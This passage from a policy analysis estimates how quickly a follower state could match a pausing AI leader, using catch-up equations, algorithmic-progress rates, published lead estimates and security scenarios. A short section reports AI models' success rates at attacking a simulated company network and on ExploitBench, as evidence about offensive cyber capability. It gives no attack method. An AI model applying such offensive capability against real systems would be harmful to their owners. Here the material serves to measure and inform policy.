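| 2 times | 0.71 | 6 months |
| 5 times | 0.45 | 8.7 months |
| 9 times | 0.33 | 10.9 months |
| 16 times | 0.25 | 13.4 months |
| 50 times | 0.14 | 19.4 months |

A follower with equal compute needs less than six months because it repeats the leader's work with more chips than the leader had at the time. H, with a sixteenth of P's compute, needs about 13.4 months. This result depends heavily on the assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute. If it rose in direct proportion, H would need about 19 months.

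H could not have stayed six months behind without help. A follower that copies nothing needs half the leader's compute to keep pace, and one with a sixteenth would fall further behind every month. The 13.4-month figure therefore applies to a holdout that came within six months of P by copying and then lost all outside help on the day P stopped.

If the copying continues, H should catch up faster. In one of Gan's variations, the follower's own research runs at 0.27 of the leader's speed, which takes about a fourteenth of the leader's compute under the square-root assumption. Diffusion provides the rest of the speed the follower needs to keep pace, and it catches up in 9.1 months. In the main case, the follower's own research is equivalent to only 1.7 percent of the leader's compute, or about a sixtieth.

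The published compute ratio of 16 to 1 and the judgment of 12 months therefore don't fit together well in this model. H may get less research out of its chips than the square root implies, for example because they are harder to use together or more of them have to serve customers. If it doesn't, its catch-up time would be closer to nine months than twelve, and a government planning a unilateral pause would have about a quarter less time than it thought.

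### The falling cost of a given capability

The second way to calculate the date is to estimate when better methods and data will have offset H's sixteenfold deficit in compute, without considering speeds. If H's stock of chips stays the same, the formula in the section on compute gives the waiting time for any yearly rate of decline in the compute needed, but choosing that rate is difficult.

For several years, the usual estimate was that better algorithms were worth a tripling of compute each year. This figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), whose data cover 2012 to 2023 and mostly concern pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The same study found that progress in other fields of computing has often been slower, with better algorithms worth a doubling of compute every one to two years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress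 (v2)* lists the estimate alongside Amodei's 2025 guess of about four times a year and a figure of about three times a year from research on the prices of open models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year.

Two studies from December 2025 arrived at higher figures. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then related each model's capability C to its training compute F:

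C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Compute and quality have both risen over time, so their effects are hard to tell apart. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k from three families of Llama models. Within each family, the developer had used the same recipe at several sizes. The average estimate was 0.168. With k fixed at this value, they calculated b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models of their time. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

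A small change in k makes a large difference to this figure. The Llama 2 models alone give a fourfold fall each year, and the Llama 3.1 models give a twentyfold fall. The full range runs from one (no saving) to fifty. For the models that made the best use of their compute at each date, rather than the most capable ones, the central estimate is nine. Ho and colleagues also assume savings are the same for small and large training runs, because they lacked the data to test this.

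MIRI's Technical Governance Team studied something closer to H's situation: how fast the training compute needed to reach a capability falls once somebody has reached it. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, the team fitted a line through the models that had reached the score with less training compute than any before them. The sixteenfold yearly fall mentioned earlier is the median across these scores, and the sixtyfold fall is a weighted average. The study's author expected the compute needed to fall about twentyfold in the following year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 200.

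| What the rate describes | Yearly fall | Time to offset a sixteenfold deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3 times | 2.5 years |
| Most capable models | 6 times | 19 months |
| Models making best use of compute | 9 times | 15 months |
| Cheapest model at a given score, median | 16 times | 12 months |
| Cheapest model at a given score, weighted average | 60 times | 8 months |

MIRI's individual lines vary so much that any average of them is fragile. The line for one score, based on two models released five weeks apart, shows the compute needed falling by a factor of two a year, while the line for the next score down shows a factor of almost 30,000. A critic commenting on MIRI's post blamed the high average on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models widely thought to have used a great deal of compute inefficiently. When the post's author repeated the calculation without them,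 the average dropped to 44 times a year, the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew that objection.

Other objections still stand, including that developers may have trained later models more specifically for the tests and that those models may have seen more of the test questions. Many later models also reason at length before they answer, which moves part of the compute they need from training to use. H might then match P's score with a model that took little compute to train, but need more chips for every task. The critic still agreed that three times a year was too low a rate for catching up, and forecast that matching a particular DeepSeek model a year later would take about a thirteenth of the compute.

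H's present lag provides a rough check on these rates. Suppose H has always trained with a sixteenth of P's compute, and both sides' training compute has grown about fivefold a year, the rate that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for the largest models. When H matches a model that P trained six months earlier, it uses about a seventh of the compute P used. A sevenfold saving in six months is about fiftyfold a year, which is near the top of MIRI's estimates. The rate is lower if the real compute deficit in individual training runs is smaller than sixteenfold, but threefold a year can hardly account for how Chinese companies have been catching up.

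H could also shorten the wait by doubling the share of its compute that goes into one final run. This would cut the sixteenfold deficit to eightfold, and at MIRI's median rate H would need nine months instead of 12. Falling chip prices would help too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the yearly improvement in computing power per dollar at about 1.3 times. Combined with a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed, this would let a holdout with a constant budget offset the sixteenfold deficit in about two years instead of two and a half, if export controls let it buy chips at ordinary prices.

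### Whether the savings would continue

All of these rates come from years in which the leaders kept working. If the leader's research caused much of the decline in cost, P's halt would slow the decline.

H would still receive some help after P stops. If P keeps serving its last model to customers, H can continue training on that model's outputs. H can also study whatever P's researchers had already published. MIRI lists distillation and synthetic data among the reasons that catching up may be faster than progress at the frontier, and neither requires P to train anything new. Companies also put more effort into a problem when they know somebody has solved it, and H would still know what P had achieved.

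But H could not learn from a model better than the one it was trying to match, whereas developers in MIRI's data often could. The record for one of the lower scores, for example, starts with a model from March 2023 and ends with one from July 2025. By then, developers matching that score could learn from far stronger systems. Historical rates over two or three years therefore probably overstate what H could save with access only to P's last model, especially once H had used up the easy gains.

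The supply of new methods could shrink as well. Epoch AI observes that many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models, came from companies with a lot of compute. How much H would lose depends on what the pause stops. Under a halt on large training runs, P's researchers could still find better methods in small experiments, and H would benefit from any that were published or leaked. A strict ban on capability research would cut off most of this supply.

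Epoch AI thinks that better data could account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. P's companies would have less reason to order new training environments during a pause, so suppliers would have fewer to resell to H later. H could still buy the ones P had already paid for.

Ho and colleagues come closer to excluding the leader's help because they left distilled models out of their estimate. But their main figure describes the most capable models of each period, most of which the richest laboratories built, so it reflects how fast leaders improve their methods while running at full speed. A holdout with a sixteenth of the compute might not sustain that rate alone.

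Suppose the compute H needs to match P's last model falls 16-fold a year, MIRI's median rate, for the first six months, while H works through P's existing methods and data. H then needs a quarter as much compute as it did at the start. If the rate then drops to threefold a year, the remaining factor of four takes another 15 months. H matches the model after 21 months, compared with 12 if the rate had stayed at 16-fold. As in Gan's model, most of the wait comes at the end, when H has to do its own research.

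The rate of savings could also rise without any help from P if H's models became good enough to do much of the work of improving algorithms. This work is largely ordinary research and engineering, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects AI systems to automate relatively early. H would have fewer chips to run these models on, but a strict pause might bar P from using its own chips for research at all.

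### A holdout that changes its plans

Both calculations reduce capability to a single number. A holdout could match P on average while trailing badly in one field, or match P in one field long before matching it overall. Ho and colleagues found that their scale predicted most benchmark scores well but underestimated Anthropic's models on programming and Google's on a test involving images. Copying is also uneven, since the savings from distillation differed greatly between science and mathematics. A government worried about cyberattacks would therefore need to estimate a separate catch-up time for cyber capability, using the gap and rate of diffusion in that field.

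The choice of scale also matters because Gan's formula assumes that diffusion closes the same share of the gap every month, which can be true on only some scales. If the last few points before P's level are much harder to copy than the first few, the share falls as H approaches that level, and H needs more than 12 months. Multiplying every score by ten changes nothing, because u is a ratio.

A larger weakness is that H cannot react to the pause in either calculation. Gan acknowledges that the follower's research programme and the growth of compute are fixed in advance. H's government might see P's halt as an opportunity. If it pooled chips so that its main project had four times as much research compute, the project's own research would run twice as fast under the square-root assumption. In the constant-speed case, this would cut the catch-up time from 12 months to about eight. H might also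 hire researchers whom the pause had left without interesting work, which would increase diffusion just when it is fading in the model.

H could slow down instead. AI Futures Project thinks that China might follow an American pause with its own rules because it also wants AI development to proceed safely. H's companies might also find it harder to raise money for a larger model if the leader were no longer advancing. There is little evidence on whether a holdout would speed up or slow down, and its response could easily shift the date it matches the leader by more than the choice between Gan's two formulas.

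Theft could make both calculations irrelevant. AI Futures Project writes that American companies are far from secure against the intelligence services of a major state. If H stole the weights of P's last model, it would match P as soon as it got them running, regardless of its lag or chip count. It would still need its own research to train a better model. The group argues that a pause could even leave the United States with a larger lead at higher levels of capability, if its companies used the time to secure their models before they built more dangerous ones.

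## How published catch-up estimates mix the three leads

The catch-up times calculated so far all concern one event, the day H matches the last model P built before it stopped. People who ask when a holdout will catch up may have a different event in mind. There are at least four possibilities:

- H matches P's best released model, which outsiders can check with public tests.
- H matches P's best internal model, which P may have kept secret.
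- H matches P's rate of progress, meaning that it could improve its models as fast as P without P's help.
- H reaches a later milestone before P does, for example a model that can carry out AI research by itself.

The model lead measures how far H is from matching P's models. How fast H progresses depends more on its compute, and which of them reaches a later milestone first also depends on P's capacity to resume. An estimate for one event, such as H matching P's models, can therefore be a poor guide to another, even if all its numbers are correct.

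### Reading a lag as the length of a pause

If a rival is six months behind, a government may think it can safely pause for six months. Scott Alexander's 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *Pause For Thought* appears to make this argument. It summarises a debate in which some participants favoured a "surgical pause", timed for the moment just before companies could build dangerous AI. Alexander imagines that the West has reached this point and that China is two years behind, and concludes that "the right length of pause is 1.9999 years".

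The arithmetic is right if "two years away" means that China would need two more years to build dangerous AI while the West made no progress. That is a forecast, whereas a measured lag is only the time since the leader had the follower's present capability. For the same six-month lag, the catch-up times in the previous section ranged from about four to 19 months, depending on the follower's chips and how much it had copied. Alexander warns that the West might not know how close it was to dangerous AI or how large its lead was. He reports that supporters of the idea want to be very conservative about both.

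His example also assumes that the West could finish building dangerous AI the moment the pause ended. More generally,

longest pause = follower's time to the milestone − restart delay − leader's remaining work

If China needed 24 months, and the West needed three months to restart and five more to finish, the West could pause for at most 16 months and still finish first.

80,000 Hours uses a lag as a forecast when it tells readers that whatever worries them about American AI can be expected from China "about six months later". The forecast holds if Chinese companies keep repeating American progress at the same pace. But scaling01's estimate of how long it would take to catch up with Mythos Preview was about twice the lag he measured at the time.

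Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, describes a much longer lead in one of two possible futures. In that future, the United States tightens its chip controls and disrupts distillation, and by 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, it fails to act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic said the lead in May 2026 was "at least several months". The longer lead depends on new policies and on American companies continuing to advance.

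A lead of that size would not necessarily allow a pause of the same length. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. At that ratio, Gan's formula for a follower that copies nothing gives catch-up times of 17 months for a 12-month lag and 22 months for a 24-month lag. Doubling the lag adds only about five months because the leader had far fewer chips when it did the earlier part of the work. A leader 12 months ahead could therefore pause for 12 months with five to spare, but if a leader 24 months ahead paused for 24 months, the follower would catch up two months before the pause ended.

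### Whether every month counts

David Sacks, formerly the White House "AI czar", has used the lag to argue against regulation. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," he said on television in June 2026. "So really, every month counts." He was objecting to an agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, not discussing a pause (Fox Business, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

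His figure is probably a lag between released models. According to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, he estimated a lead of three to six months in early 2025, reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1, which had come out about four months earlier. He estimated the lead in chips separately, putting Nvidia one and a half to two years ahead of Huawei, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition* (2025). That is a lead in chip design, not in the number of chips each country owns.

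ChinaTalk rejects the intuition that China would keep its speed if America slowed down, in which case every lost month would count in full. Suppose H is 7.5 points behind and regulation slows P by a tenth, from 1.25 to 1.125 points a month. If H continues at 1.25 points a month, it catches up in five years. If H gets four fifths of its speed from copying P, as in Gan's main case, H also slows because it has less to copy. The gap then shrinks to about 6.6 points and stays there.

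Halting for one month matters even less in the long run. P loses about 1.2 points of its lead, but a year after it resumes at its old speed, it has regained all but about 0.2 points, again because H has had less to copy.

These results depend on a diffusion share that nobody has measured. mtslive's *America First* argues similarly, without the mathematics, that if Chinese companies depend on public American models, slowing those models could slow both countries. American companies could also slow their releases more than their internal work. The author calls this speculation and wants someone to measure how much of each new Chinese model derives from American ones.

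There is currently little basis for assuming either that H would keep its speed or that it would nearly stop. In 2023 Alexander wrote that China had so far only copied American advances and had yet to show whether it could do cutting-edge research. mtslive notes that Chinese laboratories have since pioneered several techniques that American ones now use. Some of H's progress would therefore continue whatever P did, and to that extent the months lost to a pause would matter.

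### Turning chips into months

Alexander wrote about the American lead again in a 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, this time starting from chips. He put the ratio of total American to Chinese computing power at ten to one, which "corresponds to about a 1-2 year time advantage". This implies that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold to tenfold a year, which is within the range of published estimates. But Chinese models have trailed by only about seven months on average. The two figures are compatible because the conversion estimates roughly how far behind China would be if it had to rely on its own chips and research, while the measured lag is what remains after copying.

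Adding the model lead to the compute lead counts chips twice, because chips are one of the main reasons for the model lead. Adding seven months for models to one to two years for chips, for example, would give a mistaken total of 19 to 31 months. Alexander avoids this by treating the compute advantage as something that "carries over" to models. ChinaTalk also adds to the measured lag to reach its total of 13 to 14 months, but the addition is for the help China gets from following the United States, not for chips.

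Alexander compares the two countries' total chips, then supposes that America could train a model ten times bigger than China's best. That follows only if both countries put the same share of their chips into their largest training run. The slip does little harm to his argument that safety rules would hardly matter if they took up 1 or 2 percent of a training run. At 2 percent, they would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8, which by his own conversion shortens the lead by three to six days. The loss in days would be the same if the original ratio were five or 50.

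Whether an estimate compares countries or projects matters much more in a forecast of who will lead. Much of a country's compute lies outside its leading laboratories, as Epoch AI noted in the title of a May 2026 newsletter, "Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)". At 3.25 months per doubling, the fivefold national lead that AI Futures Project estimates equals about 7.5 months, but the lead of 1.5 to 2 times between the largest projects in its scenario equals only two to three months.

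Ratios of new chips can also mislead. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, or ratios of 25 to one and 50 to one. These ratios compare two companies' output in a single year and leave out the American chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent. Alexander reports a forecast that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if smuggling stopped, but only ten times as much if it continued. If Washington also allowed large sales of Nvidia chips to China, the advantage would fall to about two to one.

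### Falling behind and still finishing first

Alexander's 2023 essay also lists objections to a short pause that only some countries observe. One is that America would be where it was before, except that "China would have caught up relative to America". Another is the overhang, which would let companies make one giant jump when the pause ended. Both objections can be partly true, but the bigger America's jump after the pause, the less it has lost by letting China catch up.

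One of Gan's simulations shows how large the difference can be. At full speed, the leader would take 18 months to build a model that surpasses human scientists in every field, but it halts for 36 months first. The follower passes the leader's frozen model in month 12 and stays ahead for the remaining two years of the halt, yet the leader still reaches the milestone first, in month 39.6.

The leader can do this because its chips keep doubling every six months while it waits. By month 36 it has 64 times as many as at the start. Under the square-root assumption, it therefore works eight times as fast and finishes 18 months' worth of research in 3.6 months. The follower no longer benefits from diffusion, and its own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same capability and date. By Gan's equations, it would not reach the milestone alone until about month 48. The leader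 could wait until about month 46 to restart and still arrive first, even though the follower had matched its model almost three years earlier.

The result depends on whether the leader keeps buying chips during the halt. If its chip stock stayed frozen until the halt ended and then started growing again, the leader would need the full 18 months after restarting and would reach the milestone in month 54, about six months after the follower. A leader that kept buying chips would have to use the extra ones for something else during the halt, most likely serving customers, and keep a team able to move them to research as soon as the halt ended.

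In the paper's analysis of agreements, Gan treats losing the lead as decisive because he or she assumes a country could use even a temporary advantage before either side reached the milestone. Gan writes that if only reaching the milestone first mattered, a secret advance by the follower would not be decisive in the paper's simulation.

A fast restart also carries risks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which uses a similar model, finds that growing compute lets a developer catch up after a pause and that this can reduce the total danger. In its scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds about 0.03 to the cumulative hazard of a catastrophe while the developer waits, but later removes about 0.20 because the developer spends less time at each dangerous level of capability. A pause that begins after about month 13 increases the hazard instead. The calculation assumes that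 the danger of advancing rises only in proportion to speed. If it rose faster, the rapid catch-up that preserved the leader's position could also make a catastrophe more likely.

### Chips that do no research

People can also overestimate the value of a large chip stock. Anthropic writes that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage, and from there into a durable lead". This is plausible for companies in a race, which Anthropic was describing, because they can use extra chips for experiments. If the rules of a pause forbid those experiments, owning more chips doesn't give a company this algorithmic advantage.

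Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much research a leader would have to continue to stay ahead. At full speed, the leader puts half of its compute into making its models more capable. If it cuts that share to about 0.86 percent, it advances just fast enough to keep its lead over the follower. If it cuts the share to 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months, even though the leader owns the same number of chips in both cases.

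The threshold is this low because the follower in Gan's main case can do little by itself. In the variation where the follower's own research runs at 27 percent of the leader's pace, the same formula gives a threshold of about 3.6 percent. If the leader stays only just above the threshold, its lead can shrink to nearly nothing, and any accident or delay would then let the follower pass.

### The estimates compared

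The table shows what the main estimates assume about the leader. "Released model", "internal model", "rate of progress" and "later milestone" refer to the four events listed at the start of this section.

| Estimate | What it measures | Assumption about the leader | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten, 2023: 2 years, hypothetical | Time the rival needs to build dangerous AI | Is on the verge of building it and can restart at once | Later milestone |
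| Astral Codex Ten, 2025: 1 to 2 years | A tenfold ratio of national compute, converted into time | Uses its chips to train models | None without an estimate of copying |
| Sacks, in Fox Business: 6 to 9 months | Probably the lag between released models | Keeps advancing | Released model, if the follower keeps its speed |
| 80,000 Hours: about 6 months | A measured lag, used as a forecast | Keeps advancing | Released model, if the follower keeps its speed |
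| Anthropic: 12 to 24 months by 2028 | The lead in one hypothetical future | Keeps advancing and is better protected against copying | Released model |
| Gan's starting point, from AI Futures Project: 12 months | A judgment of how long the follower needs after a halt | Stops completely | Released model, if the leader has nothing better in reserve |
| Gan's simulation: month 39.6 | When the leader finishes after a 36-month halt | Keeps adding chips and restarts at once | Later milestone |

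None of these estimates gives a date for matching the leader's internal models or its unaided rate of progress. Only Gan's two figures describe a leader that has stopped for a stated time. The six-to-nine-month estimates that officials and campaigners quote most readily come from a period when American companies were advancing as fast as they could.

### Four answers for P and H

In the running example, H matches P's best released model in month 12. The calculations in the previous section give a range of about eight months to two and a half years, and theft could make the date earlier.

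When H matches P's best internal model depends on what P has not released, which the example does not specify. Suppose P has an unreleased model that is 3.75 points better than its best public one, equal to three months of work at P's old speed. If H improves steadily at half that speed, it matches the unreleased model in month 18. If H relies on copying and can copy only public models, it has to cover the last 3.75 points through its own research at 0.25 points a month, and matches the model in month 27, three months after P's pause ends. If P released the model at the start of the pause, H could copy it too and would match it in about month 15.

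H was already improving as fast as P before the pause, and during the pause it improves faster than P because P has stopped. Neither fact shows that H could sustain P's old rate without help. If H relies on copying, its own research supplies only a fifth of that rate. Under the square-root assumption, H would need 25 times as much research compute to reach P's old rate on its own, unless better models made its research more productive. The figures in the example are not enough to work out a date.

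Whether P or H reaches a later milestone first depends on how far it is beyond P's last model. If P restarts in month 24 at its old rate and without delay, and H has been improving at half that rate, H is first to any milestone less than 15 points beyond that model, and P is first to anything more distant. If H has had to rely on its own research since month 12, the limit falls to 3.75 points. A six-month restart delay would raise these limits to 22.5 and about 5.6 points. A forecast would also require knowing how many points separate P's last model from a given milestone, such as a model that can do AI research by itself, and nobody has measured that distance.

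## Which lead matters for which security threat

A lead that protects P against one threat from H may be useless against another. A government that says it must not lose the AI race may fear several things besides H reaching a milestone first. H might break into P's power grid next week, H might use a short period of superiority to force concessions, or H's economy might outgrow P's for decades.

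### Attacks with models a state already has

Suppose H wants to attack companies and government offices in P over the internet. H needs a model that can find and exploit flaws in their systems and enough compute to run it for the attack, and it must act before P's defenders close the flaws. P's capacity to resume doesn't affect any of these conditions on the day of the attack.

More attempts can partly make up for a weaker model. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

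1 − (1 − p)^n

On the simulated company network described earlier, Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and the best American model in seven. At those rates, K3 would need 22 attempts for a 90 percent chance of at least one success, and the American model would need two. An attacker with enough chips could run the extra attempts. But copies of one model often fail for the same reason, so their attempts aren't fully independent. On ExploitBench, K3 never took full control of a target, and if its chance of doing so is zero, running more copies wouldn't help.

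Each attempt also takes more compute than it used to. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Heim explains that a model trained to reason might take ten seconds to answer a question that once took one, and nobody else can use the chips it runs on during that time. H's smaller stock of chips therefore limits how many attacks it can run at once. This may not protect P much, since an attacker can choose a few valuable targets while a defender has to protect every potential target.

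P's unused chips would do little to stop an attack already under way, because P would have to load defensive models onto them, give the models access to the affected systems, and check and install the repairs. By then H may have copied the files it wanted. Restarting research would help even less, because P would need months to train a better model. The chips help most if P is using them to search its own software for flaws before H attacks. A halt on large training runs would allow this, but a cap on all uses of compute might not.

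Even then, more copies of P's last model help only if that model can find the flaws that H's model exploits. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, cyberwarfare will matter less if AI lets defenders find and repair flaws first, but the balance of power could shift decisively if the best model can hack anyone who defends with a weaker one. The blog adds that hacking has no equivalent of the mutually assured destruction that restrains nuclear states. That is true of hacking alone, but a state that knows who attacked it can respond with sanctions or conventional weapons.

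For this threat, P should compare models in the field of the attack, including those that laboratories keep private, because a government can attack with a model it never releases. In late 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that new Chinese models were especially disappointing at cybersecurity, so a Chinese model that had caught up on average might still be weak at cyberattacks.

### An advantage used before the other side can restart

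H could also try to use a temporary lead to make a permanent change, for example by seizing territory while its AI can disable P's air defences. To succeed, H needs models far enough ahead to make a difference, the ability to put them to military use, and enough time to finish before P catches up. That time depends heavily on P's restart delay and on how long P takes to decide to restart.

The follower might have the better model for about 26 months, judging by Gan's simulation of a 36-month halt. In the simulation, the follower draws level in month 12. By Gan's equations, the leader overtakes it again in about month 38, two months after restarting.

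The size of that lead depends on how long the leader waits after the follower catches up. The table measures the lead in months of work at the leader's old full speed and covers two cases. In Gan's main case, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's pace. In the second case it runs at 25 percent, which is the pace of a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute under Gan's square-root assumption.

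| Months until the leader restarts | Follower's lead, at 13 percent | Follower's lead, at 25 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 months | 1.4 months |
| 6 | 1.8 months | 2.8 months |
| 12 | 4 months | 6.2 months |
| 24 | 10 months | 14.4 months |

If P restarts within three months, H has a lead of about a month, which it may find hard to use because armed forces need time to test new software, fit it into weapons and train people to work with it. If P restarts after two years, H's lead is much more serious. Anthropic has called an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 "enormously advantageous". If that is right, a similar lead for H ought to worry P just as much, even if P could erase it soon after restarting.

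Nobody knows how large a lead has to be before a state can use it decisively. In the paper, Gan tries values from zero to 18 months of full-speed progress. The required lead probably differs between weapons, since H could use a new hacking model within days but would need much longer to build a fleet of autonomous aircraft.

### First arrival at AI that automates AI research

A government may instead fear that whoever first automates AI research will improve its systems too quickly for anyone to catch up. In that case, how much research each side can do after H matches P's last model matters more than P's position on that day. Gan's scenario runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader reaches that endpoint first, in month 39.6, despite its 36-month halt.

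The main reason is that the follower's own research runs at only 0.131 of the leader's pace. With research capacity doubling every 12 months on both sides, the finishing months follow from two equations:

leader: 2^(T/12) = 2^(R/12) + N

follower: 2^(T/12) = 2^(C/12) + N/r

T is the month a side finishes, R is the month the leader restarts, and C is the month the follower catches up. r is the follower's research speed relative to the leader's. N is the work left, which is 2^(18/12) − 1, or about 1.83, for a leader that would need 18 months at full speed. If R is 36, the right-hand side for the leader is 8 + 1.83, so the leader finishes in month 39.6. If C is 12 and r is 0.131, the right-hand side for the follower is 2 + 14, so the follower finishes in month 48.

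The table shows what happens to this result when the assumptions change.

| Change to Gan's main case | Leader finishes | Follower finishes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 39.6 | Month 48 |
| Leader adds no chips during its halt | Month 54 | Month 48 |
| Only nine months of full-speed work are left | Month 37.4 | Month 34.2 |
| Follower quadruples its research compute after drawing level | Month 39.6 | Month 38 |
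| Follower's own research runs at 25 percent from the start | Month 39.6 | Month 38.1 |
| Same as the row above, but the leader halts for only 24 months | Month 30.5 | Month 38.1 |

The 25 percent row is a concern for anyone relying on Gan's result. The value of 0.131 corresponds to 1.7 percent of the leader's compute, whereas 80,000 Hours and others estimate China's share at about a sixteenth of the leader's, or 6 percent. If Chinese companies used their chips as effectively as American companies do, the follower would narrowly win. With a 24-month halt, as in the running example, the leader would still have more than seven months to spare.

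A distant milestone also helps the leader by giving it more time to use its greater research capacity. If little work is left, the follower can finish before the leader restarts. Gan reports that AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this stretch range from nine to 18 months, so the nine-month row matches the shortest of them.

There is some evidence that the follower's own research is slow. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*, heads of Chinese laboratories said in January 2026 that a shortage of compute forced them to concentrate on current projects. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies less than a 20 percent chance of surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. But he presumably assumed that these rivals would keep advancing rather than stop for three years.

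H could lose some of its research capacity during the pause. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that chips rented abroad make up nearly a quarter of China's AI compute, and smuggled chips another fifth. In the 25 percent case, losing the rented chips at the start would delay the follower from month 38 to about month 40, roughly level with the leader. Losing both kinds would delay it to about month 43, but the leader's government can hardly remove smuggled chips already in Chinese data centres.

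Pooling would have the opposite effect. AI Futures Project imagines a Chinese national project with about ten times DeepSeek's compute, so the fourfold increase in the table is modest by comparison. Gan's result therefore holds for a follower that remains short of research compute or for a halt that ends well before 36 months, but not for every holdout that starts with fewer chips.

### Lasting advantage from wide deployment

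A state could build the best model and still fall behind if its rival uses AI in far more factories, laboratories and offices. Chan testified that the Chinese government's goal is to use AI across manufacturing, health care, research and public services, rather than to develop artificial general intelligence.

Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, asks when an early lead of this kind lasts. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models two economies in which AI can replace human labour completely. The model follows the gap between them in the quality of their technology (x), in how widely they deploy AI (z) and in their hardware (h). Together with ordinary capital, these determine the gap in income (y). All the gaps are logarithms of ratios, so zero means that the two sides are equal. Once the leader's initial advantages have faded and as long as hardware is plentiful, the gaps change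 at these rates:

change in x = λx·x + β·z

change in z = ρ·x + λz·z

change in h = μ·y + λh·h

A negative λ means that a gap tends to close, for example because the follower copies the leader's technology. The other terms can widen the gaps because companies learn from using AI (β), better AI encourages wider use (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ).

With plentiful hardware, the economies converge if λx + λz is negative and

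λx·λz > β·ρ

The left side of the inequality measures how strongly the gaps tend to close, and the right side how strongly technology and deployment reinforce each other. If hardware limits deployment, learning depends on the hardware gap instead. Where investment also responds quickly to productivity, convergence then requires λx + λh + μ to be negative and

λx·(λh + μ) > β·μ

In one of Sytsma's examples, all three λ are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. The economies would diverge if hardware were plentiful, because 0.0225 is less than 0.08, but they converge when it is scarce, because 0.015 is more than 0.01. A hardware shortage can therefore keep a leader from pulling further and further ahead. But if the leader spends enough of its income on hardware, μ rises and the shortage mostly holds back its poorer rival.

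Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, giving the leader a head start of three to 24 months. The economies converged in about a fifth of the simulations. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A longer head start made gaps this large more common, raising their share from 46 to 62 percent where investment responded quickly. But it hardly changed how often the economies converged.

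These shares depend mostly on whether better AI speeds up further improvement across a whole economy, which nobody has measured, so they are not probabilities of what will happen. In the simulations, a positive λx means that it does, and 1,942 of the 2,024 simulations that reached a hundredfold gap had a positive λx. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five eighths of all simulations had a positive λx by design. Roughly 78 percent of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others.

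Sytsma doesn't simulate a situation that a pause can create, in which H has better technology but P has more hardware and uses AI more widely. One can extend the equations to this case by leaving out hardware limits and starting them on the day P resumes research. The side that is ahead in a weighted sum of the technology and deployment gaps then eventually pulls away. The two gaps count equally in Sytsma's example of divergence without self-improving AI, while technology counts about 2.4 times as much as deployment in the example with self-improving AI.

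Suppose H's technology is twice as good when P resumes, but P gets three times as much work out of the AI it has deployed. P would pull away in the example where AI doesn't improve itself, but H would pull away in the example where it does. Having a worse model than H for two years could therefore do lasting economic damage to P if AI greatly speeds up its own development. Otherwise, P's wider deployment might matter more, as long as the pause allows that deployment.

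Acting early also matters in Sytsma's simulations. When the follower tried to hold back a leader that already had five times its income, its strongest measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12 percent with it.

Sytsma does not claim that a much richer state would dominate its rival militarily. That depends on institutions, deterrence and political choices, which the model leaves out. The model also assumes that AI works reliably and stays under human control, although fear of losing that control is one of the main reasons for wanting a pause.

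### Whether the ability to restart is enough

Falling behind for a while could be dangerous even for a participant (P) that keeps buying chips and holding its teams together. H could attack P's means of restarting, use its better AI to speed up its own research, or steal P's models.

An attack is the most serious of these possibilities. While H is ahead, it might sabotage data centres with its better models, strike them with missiles, or blockade Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. P's ability to restart may even invite such an attack, because if H knows its lead will vanish two months after P resumes, it has a reason to strike before then.

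Neither Gan nor Sytsma models an attack, but Gan's equations give a rough idea of how much damage P could withstand. In the main case, P could lose nine tenths of its chips in month 36 and still finish first, in month 45. If the follower's research runs at 25 percent of P's pace and P restarts in month 24, P could lose three quarters of its chips but not nine tenths. P can lose so many because research speed rises only with the square root of compute. The calculation also assumes that P restarts immediately and that its remaining chip stock keeps doubling every six months, which is optimistic for a country under attack.

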